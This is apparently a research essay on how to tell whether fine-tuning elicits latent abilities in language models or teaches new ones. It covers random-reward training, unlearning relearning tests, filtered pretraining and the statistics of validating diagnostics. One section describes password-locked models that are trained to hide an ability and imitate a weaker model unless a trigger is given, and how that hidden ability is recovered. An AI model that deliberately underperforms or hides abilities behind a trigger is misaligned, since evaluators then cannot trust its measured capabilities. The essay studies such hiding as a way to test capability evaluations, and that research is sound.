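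Another dataset, LIAR, has two unrelated sets of labels for its political statements, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. Every method's answers agreed better with the leaning labels when the prompt asked about leaning, and nearly all still did when it asked about accuracy. Similarly, when the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, nearly every method's answers matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the labels for sexually explicit content.

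These datasets show that an unsupervised gain comes from inside the model but may elicit a different ability from the one the researcher asked for. A single set of correct answers would hide this difference, and on a real task without labels, the researcher would have no way to notice it.

Unbalanced training data could also hurt performance. One dataset contained sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were harmless, no method that used those examples scored above 0.75 at ranking malicious sequences above harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained only on an easier labelled task reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.67 on the 8-billion one. On mathematics solutions, though, two of the probing methods did as well or better when every training example was wrong.

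Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, which resemble a random-label control because they have no objectively right answer. A good method should give confident scores to the mathematics solutions and middling scores to the opinions. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics, which would be 50 per cent if a method treated both kinds of statement alike. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60 per cent, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well. Confident labels are therefore a poor sign that the model has the relevant ability.

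### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the usual reward for correct answers in reinforcement learning with rewards that carried less information, or none. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model started at 49.4 per cent and gained the following:

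| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Answer in the requested box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

A coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so this looks like a clear case of elicitation. But the gains did not carry over well to other models or newer problems. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little under uninformative rewards or got worse. On the 2025 AIME competition, held after the models' training data ended, the Qwen model's score changed by −0.4 to 4.5 points under rewards not based on the correct answer. That test has 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

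Shao and colleagues found that the model wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run any. It got 60.9 per cent of those answers right, and 28.0 per cent of the others. (A table in the paper gives the second figure as 35.0, but only 28.0 fits the overall score of 49.4.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

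Random rewards can favour code because the training algorithm, GRPO, clips its updates. Without clipping, random rewards should cancel out, because GRPO compares each sampled answer's reward with the average of its group. Clipping limits how far an update can raise a word's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a word with a probability of 0.10 can rise only to 0.12, but a word at 0.85 is not held back, because its limit would be 1.02 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Common words can therefore gain more than rare ones. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the steady gain disappeared, though individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

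In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the Qwen model had already seen the MATH-500 problems. When they gave it the first 60 per cent of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model's rate fell to zero.

They then made a control that no model could have memorised, using a program to generate arithmetic expressions from random numbers after the model's release. The expressions took up to 20 steps to calculate. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on problems of five and ten steps. With random rewards, its training was unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse. The researchers attribute small gains at five steps to learning the answer format, and these gains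 faded at ten steps.

The comparison isn't perfectly matched. Answers such as 8586.00036544592 are almost impossible to get exactly right, so the "correct" reward gave partial credit for close answers, and 8,586 would have earned almost full marks. The random reward was either 0 or 1. More importantly, bare expressions don't look like MATH-500 problems. Fresh numbers rule out remembered answers, but a habit such as writing code may also help less on these problems. Shao and colleagues had found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which remembered answers alone would not explain.

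The fresh arithmetic is also not a positive control, because the model already knew how to add and divide, and random rewards could in principle have elicited better use of those skills. It does test whether the MATH-500 gain came from recalling specific answers, and the result supports that explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studies the same idea by looking inside the network, and proposes that such training makes Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

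### How the explanation has changed

Part of the original gain may reflect a low starting score. In a critique of such papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the same model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain disappeared when they measured the starting score without the chat template, the standard formatting around each question. The Spurious Rewards team replied that their results held across several prompts. They also reported that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. Because irrelevant text can produce a similar gain, the gain from random rewards is unlikely to be new learning.

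Shao and colleagues have also become more definite in their explanation. In 2025 they wrote that training must be "surfacing useful reasoning representations learned during pretraining", but left the mechanism open. Their revised abstract, from February 2026, centres on the clipping bias and describes gains from random rewards as ones that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that other researchers include such rewards as controls.

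Neither clipping nor memorised answers seems to explain every case. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the clipping bias is too small to be a useful signal. They report similar gains in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen model, and propose that random rewards do less harm to a model that already gets most answers right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

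Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide the most informative later experiment. They used saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from the end of pretraining and from the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen data. The task was synthetic arithmetic. Each version wrote a set of answers, the researchers attached random rewards, and both versions then trained on exactly the same answers and rewards, 16 times each:

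| Answers written by | Version trained | Starting score | Best run | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 points |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 points |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more on average from either set of answers, so the difference must come from the model being trained. The problems were synthetic, so remembered test answers are unlikely to explain it.

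The best runs are not typical. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points each on average. Choosing the best of 16 runs by test score can also introduce up to 4 bits of information about the right answers, which the random rewards were supposed to exclude. Mao and colleagues define a model's *reachability* as the highest expected score that a permitted training procedure can achieve, and by that definition the averages matter more than the best runs. If other experiments vary as much from run to run, a single OLMo run without a gain is also weak evidence that the model had nothing to elicit.

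In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens, leaving no problem to solve. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, training a mid-training version of the model on these prompts with random rewards raised its score on real problems from 20.5 per cent to 68.5 per cent in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, scores stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. This training could not have taught the model arithmetic, so a gain here is good evidence of elicitation, though the best run again overstates its size.

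Nobody appears to have trained a model with random rewards on an arbitrary assignment, but the result is predictable. Because the rewards are unrelated to the answers, accuracy on the invented people must stay at 12.5 per cent when averaged over all possible assignments. On the reassigned people, average accuracy can't exceed 14.3 per cent, which a model could reach by abandoning its prior. The same limit applies to the shuffled names, because random rewards don't indicate the right shuffle either. Random rewards would therefore produce the same result on a task that needs 14 bits and one that needs 1,375.

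Planting an ability in a model could help settle the dispute over Qwen. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on newly generated problems with their answers, and another on worked solutions to different problems of the same kind. She would then train both copies, and an unmodified third, with the same random rewards and test all three on the first set of problems. If only the first copy improved, remembered answers would be the likely cause. If the second also improved, random rewards could also bring out a method that the model had learned but seldom used.

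## How well must a diagnostic do on controls before its verdict on a real task counts?

A diagnostic's verdict on a real task should count only after the diagnostic has been right on many positive and negative controls. Positive controls alone prove little, because a diagnostic that returned "new learning" for every training run would pass all of them. It would fail the negative controls that use shuffled names and nonsense names, but both are simple puzzles about labels. Researchers who study hidden abilities have made negative controls out of harder tasks, including programming, mathematics and biology.

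### Abilities hidden behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned strong models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated the poor code of a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked model without the password and measured how much of its ability came back.

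The password makes this an unusually certain negative control, because anyone who types it can see that the model has the ability. It also limits the task's novelty. If the password is ten random lower-case letters, a program that adds it to every prompt needs only 47 bits for the letters and a line of code to insert them, however hard the programming problems are.

On tasks with long answers, such as code and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it took a few hundred. A researcher who treated anything above 50 examples as new learning would therefore mistake elicitation on MMLU for new learning. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information than a single letter does. The two cases look less different when measured in bits, because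 300 four-way answers carry at most about 600 bits and one page of code can carry several hundred.

Reinforcement learning restored most of the ability in programming, but only when the locked model already got enough answers right to earn some rewards. In mathematics, the locked model imitated such a weak model that training had little to reinforce. A diagnostic that checks whether rewards improve the score would have missed an ability that was certainly present.

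How someone hides an ability also affects how hard it is to recover. In a toy experiment with 18-million-parameter models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues made abilities harder to recover with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen inputs. On a code-generation task, prompting failed to restore the ability and only fine-tuning worked. Negative controls need to include some of these harder cases, or a diagnostic could pass by recognising only abilities that are easy to recover.

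### Training on some facts to recover others

Research on unlearning, which is training meant to remove information from a model, has produced another kind of test. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that the fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the year had been 1949, pretraining would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights afterwards would not differ in any predictable way, or in symbols

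I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning, U the unlearning procedure and I the mutual information.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use a relearning test. They collect facts that give practically no information about one another, apply unlearning to all of them, retrain the model on 628 and ask about another 157. Any of the 157 that the model then gets right must therefore have stayed in its weights after unlearning.

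On facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, models that went through unlearning and then retraining reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged other knowledge. Deeb and Roger also ran the test on a model that had nothing to recover. They invented people with random birth years, which the model had never seen, and trained it on some of them. Its best score on the others was 31.2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four options.

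The recovery rate should be corrected for guessing. If the original model scores 90 per cent, a model that only guesses, and so scores 25 per cent, has a recovery rate of 25/90, or 28 per cent. If the original model scores 60 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means a score of 53 per cent, which is only 79 per cent of the distance from guessing to the original score.

The correction matters for one of Deeb and Roger's less expected results. When they first taught the model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35 per cent, close to guessing. Unlearning may have removed the facts, or retraining may have failed to recover them. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could miss facts if each were hidden in a different part of the network.

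They therefore built a case where the answer was known for certain. They trained the birthdays into the first half of the model's layers until it got 98 per cent right, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on others to 83 per cent. This is a good negative control because the layers that held the facts never changed.

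The relearning test can also identify negative controls among real facts. If a model fails on a set of historical dates, and training on some of them also restores correct answers on the others, the model had already stored the others. The same reasoning doesn't work for skills, because practice on some sums should improve performance on others.

### Models that never read the relevant text

A positive control based on a real subject needs a model that has not learned that subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter removed 8.42 per cent of documents from the main collection, and scores on unrelated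 subjects did not fall noticeably.

An experimenter can give both models the same biology questions, which one model may answer from memory while the other has to learn the facts. Wording, answer format and difficulty then can't explain a difference in the diagnostic's reading. The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so they lacked the facts but could read and use them.

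O'Brien and colleagues also used circuit breaking to suppress the biology knowledge of the unfiltered model. They then fine-tuned the suppressed and filtered models on WikiText, a set of encyclopedia articles, which they used as training data unrelated to biology. The suppressed knowledge soon returned, while the filtered models' scores did not change. When they instead trained on text about the filtered-out biology, the filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

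Multiple-choice shortcuts make these models harder to use as controls. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original questions. O'Brien and colleagues had trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50 per cent, which a model could also score by knowing a third of the answers and guessing the rest. Even training on deliberately false biology often raised the filtered models' scores, which the researchers attribute to such shortcuts. They therefore relied on 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone, and on 1,076 for which the model had to judge each answer separately.

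The filters may also have missed some documents, and nobody knows how many bits the filtered subject contains. Comparing the two models can show whether a diagnostic's reading moves in the right direction on a real subject, but it can't calibrate that reading in bits as the occupation tasks can.

### What a diagnostic should have to pass

Six requirements follow from these results and from the ways in which the three diagnostics can fail.

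1. It gives the right verdict on positive and negative controls, with a separate error rate for each. In a set of 18 positive controls and two negative ones, a diagnostic that always returned "new learning" would be 90 per cent accurate.

2. Its reading grows with novelty in bits. Any two tasks differ in many ways, but a steady rise over a series is harder to produce by accident. The experimenter could first teach the model to sort 500 invented people into 5, 50 or 500 groups, then give each group a random occupation. The occupations contain 15, 150 or 1,500 bits, while the people, sentences and answer words stay the same.

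3. Its reading is about the same for contradicting and no-prior tasks of equal novelty. Otherwise "new learning" may mean only that the model started out confidently wrong. The hypothetical weight distances for the occupation tasks would fail here, because contradiction multiplied them by 2 to 2.5 and a hundredfold increase in novelty by only 1.6 to 2.

4. Changing the answer format leaves the verdict alone. Replying with "B" instead of "lawyer", or with a fixed phrase around the answer, adds a few bits at most if the prompt explains it. The MMLU result shows how easily answer length can affect a count of examples.

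5. The verdict is stable over random seeds, learning rates and model families. Donoway and colleagues note that a high learning rate may reach a lower final loss but cost more bits along the way, while a low one may do the reverse.

6. The researcher fixes the threshold on some controls and tests it on others. With three controls of each kind, a measure that responds to nothing relevant has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all the positive ones above all the negative ones. If she tries seven unrelated measures, the chance that at least one does so is 30 per cent. The test controls should also differ in kind, so a threshold set on occupation tasks might face locked models and filtered pretraining.

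Requirements 2 and 3 need tasks whose novelty can be counted, and only artificial controls currently provide them. For the other requirements, locked models and real facts also work.

### How many controls are enough

*Bits That Count* describes EDL's patterns as ones that reliably distinguish elicitation from new learning. How strong a claim of reliability can be depends on the number of controls behind it. Suppose a diagnostic makes no errors on 20 positive controls. If its true error rate were e, the chance of this would be (1 − e)²⁰. Setting that to 5 per cent gives

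e = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

so a perfect record is still compatible with an error rate of about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. One error in 20 raises the limit to 22 per cent. To bring it down to 5 per cent takes 59 controls without an error, and for 1 per cent it takes 299. The negative controls need the same numbers again. If the 20 controls consist of ten of each kind, the limit for each is 26 per cent.

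The formula assumes independent controls, and repeated runs of the same task are not independent. If the 20 controls are really four tasks with five random seeds each, and results within a task have a correlation of 0.8, the standard correction makes them equivalent to 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about five, independent controls. With no errors in five, the error rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. Once there are enough seeds to show how much the reading varies, a fixed budget is better spent on new task designs and new models than on more seeds.

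The chance that a verdict is right also depends on how common new learning is among real tasks. Suppose a diagnostic correctly identifies 90 per cent of new learning and 90 per cent of elicitation, and that 10 of 100 real tasks involve new learning. It will return "new learning" for 9 of those 10, but also for 9 of the other 90. Half of its "new learning" verdicts are therefore wrong. Its "elicitation" verdicts are right 81 times out of 82, although 90 per cent of the tasks were elicitation to begin with. For other proportions, the same diagnostic does as follows:

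| Real tasks that involve new learning | "New learning" verdicts that are right | "Elicitation" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% | 50% |

Nobody knows which row applies. Short fine-tuning runs on tasks close to the pretraining data probably belong near the top, and long runs on a specialised subject further down. A paper can report the result for several proportions and let readers choose.

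If one task in ten involves new learning, a diagnostic must misclassify no more than about 1.1 per cent of elicitation tasks for its "new learning" verdicts to be 90 per cent reliable. Demonstrating that would take nearly 270 independent negative controls without an error. This is feasible for small models and short tasks, but hardly for pairs of models that need separate pretraining.

A second diagnostic helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's. If it had the same error rates and also returned "new learning", the probability of new learning would rise from 50 to 90 per cent with fully independent errors, but would stay at 50 if the two tests always made the same mistakes. We can use the controls to estimate which case is closer to the truth, by counting how often both diagnostics fail on the same task.

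The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Mistaking a latent dangerous ability for new learning would make the ability seem harder to elicit than it is. People who test for dangerous abilities should therefore care most about a diagnostic's record on negative controls.

### Would success on controls carry over to real tasks?

The most serious objection is that controls are cleaner than real tasks. The invented people are entirely new to a model and a password-locked ability is entirely present, whereas a course in chemistry probably mixes new material with things the model already knows. Medical researchers call a similar problem spectrum bias. A test that separates very ill patients from healthy volunteers well may do much worse on people who arrive at a clinic with mild or confusing symptoms.

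Some evidence already suggests that artificial cases behave differently from natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their locked models follow a simple rule and that natural hidden abilities may be less prominent in the network. In their toy experiment, abilities locked by later fine-tuning were easier to recover than those locked from the start. Deeb and Roger found a difference in the opposite direction, with two unlearning methods suppressing fine-tuned facts far more thoroughly than pretrained ones. So we can't correct for artificiality by assuming that it always makes recovery easier.

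Real tasks may also lack a natural dividing line between elicitation and creation. Li and Liu describe supervised fine-tuning as giving each demonstrated answer an energy of −β log(p_demo / p₀), where p_demo is its probability in the training data and p₀ its probability under the pretrained model. They place the boundary at the limit where p₀ goes to zero and the energy goes to minus infinity. But a language model's probabilities practically never reach zero, so real answers can lie anywhere on a continuous scale.

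One reply is to build controls that are mixed by known amounts. The experimenter can again teach a model eight groups of invented people before the main task, but leave some of the 500 out. Each group then gets its own occupation, and each remaining person gets a random one, which adds 3 bits. If the model starts by guessing and ends with every answer right, the mixtures look like this:

| People without a group | Novelty in bits | Share of the bits that are individual occupations | Share of the gain that comes from the groups |
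|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 30 | 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 165 | 91% | 90% |
| 50% | 765 | 98% | 50% |
| All | 1,500 | 100% | 0% |

In the 10 per cent mixture, nine-tenths of the improvement comes from what the model already knew, but nine-tenths of the information is new, so either "elicitation" or "new learning" would be a defensible verdict. A diagnostic calibrated on a series of such mixtures could give a proportion instead, but its user has to say whether it is a proportion of the improvement or of the information.

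The people without a group must be people the model has never sorted. If the experimenter instead made exceptions of 10 per cent of the people in the groups, the model would also have to learn who the exceptions were, which would raise the total from 165 bits to about 350.

Each question in these mixtures is either old or new, whereas real questions often need both old and new knowledge. Suppose each question in a chemistry task draws on five facts and the model lacks one fact in ten. Before training, it can answer only 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the questions, so the missing tenth of the facts accounts for 41 points of the possible score, compared with about nine in the occupation mixture. A researcher could build controls with several steps per question, but she would need to know how many steps the real questions take and how those steps depend on one another.

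Another reply is to match the controls to the real task in format, length, starting loss and difficulty. This removes only the differences that the researcher knows about and can measure. The filtered and unfiltered biology models avoid much of this problem by using real questions, but they cover one subject at one model size.

For tasks made up of separate facts, the relearning test can partly check the real task itself. Suppose training on some chemistry facts raises a model's score on those facts from 20 to 70 per cent, and its score on other chemistry facts that it could not have inferred from 20 to 55 per cent. At least 35 of the 50 points gained on the trained facts then required no new chemistry knowledge, and came either from facts the model already knew or from a better grasp of the question format. The remaining 15 points could be new learning, or old knowledge that training on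 other facts did not bring out.

None of these replies shows that success on controls will carry over completely to real tasks. Failure carries over more easily, because if a diagnostic can't recognise 500 random facts as new, there is no good reason to trust it to recognise new chemistry. A pass is most convincing when the real task falls within the controls' range on measures such as answer length, number of training examples and starting loss.

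### What to report beside a verdict

Li and Liu argue that claims about capabilities should specify the mechanism behind a gain as well as its size. They also point out that a comparison of training methods means little without the source of the demonstrations, because answers written by a stronger model can contain information that the trained model lacked. A report on an elicitation diagnostic needs the same details, together with the diagnostic's record. The entries below are invented, for a run on four-option chemistry questions:

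| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and sampling budget | A named pretrained checkpoint, 100 samples per question before training |
| Meaning of "new learning" | Information that the training data had to supply |
| Training data | 1,000 questions with answers from a textbook |
| Score and loss | 20% to 70% accuracy, starting loss 2.4 bits per answer |
| Diagnostic and settings | Total EDL, best of six learning rates, five seeds, same search for controls |
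| Thresholds, fixed beforehand | Elicitation below 220 bits, new learning above 600 |
| Negative controls not used to set thresholds | 30 designs, no errors, 3 undecided, error rate below 10% |
| Positive controls not used to set thresholds | 30 designs, 1 error, 4 undecided, error rate below 15% |
| Range of the controls | One-word answers, 500 to 5,000 examples, starting loss 2 to 10 bits |
| Reading on the real task | 260 bits, from 190 to 330 over the seeds |
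| Facts left out of training | Score rose from 20% to 55% |
| Verdict | Undecided |

The limits on the error rates are 95 per cent confidence limits. A paper that gives a definite verdict should also state how likely that verdict is to be right if 10, 50 or 90 per cent of comparable tasks involve new learning.

The verdict here should be "undecided" because the reading lies between the two thresholds, and one seed alone would have indicated elicitation. The verdict should also be "undecided" when the real task falls outside the range of the controls, however extreme the reading. The report should include the share of controls left undecided, because a diagnostic can avoid nearly all errors by reaching a verdict only on the easiest cases. In this example, the diagnostic left 7 of 60 controls undecided, so a researcher who tested ten similar tasks should expect about one undecided verdict.
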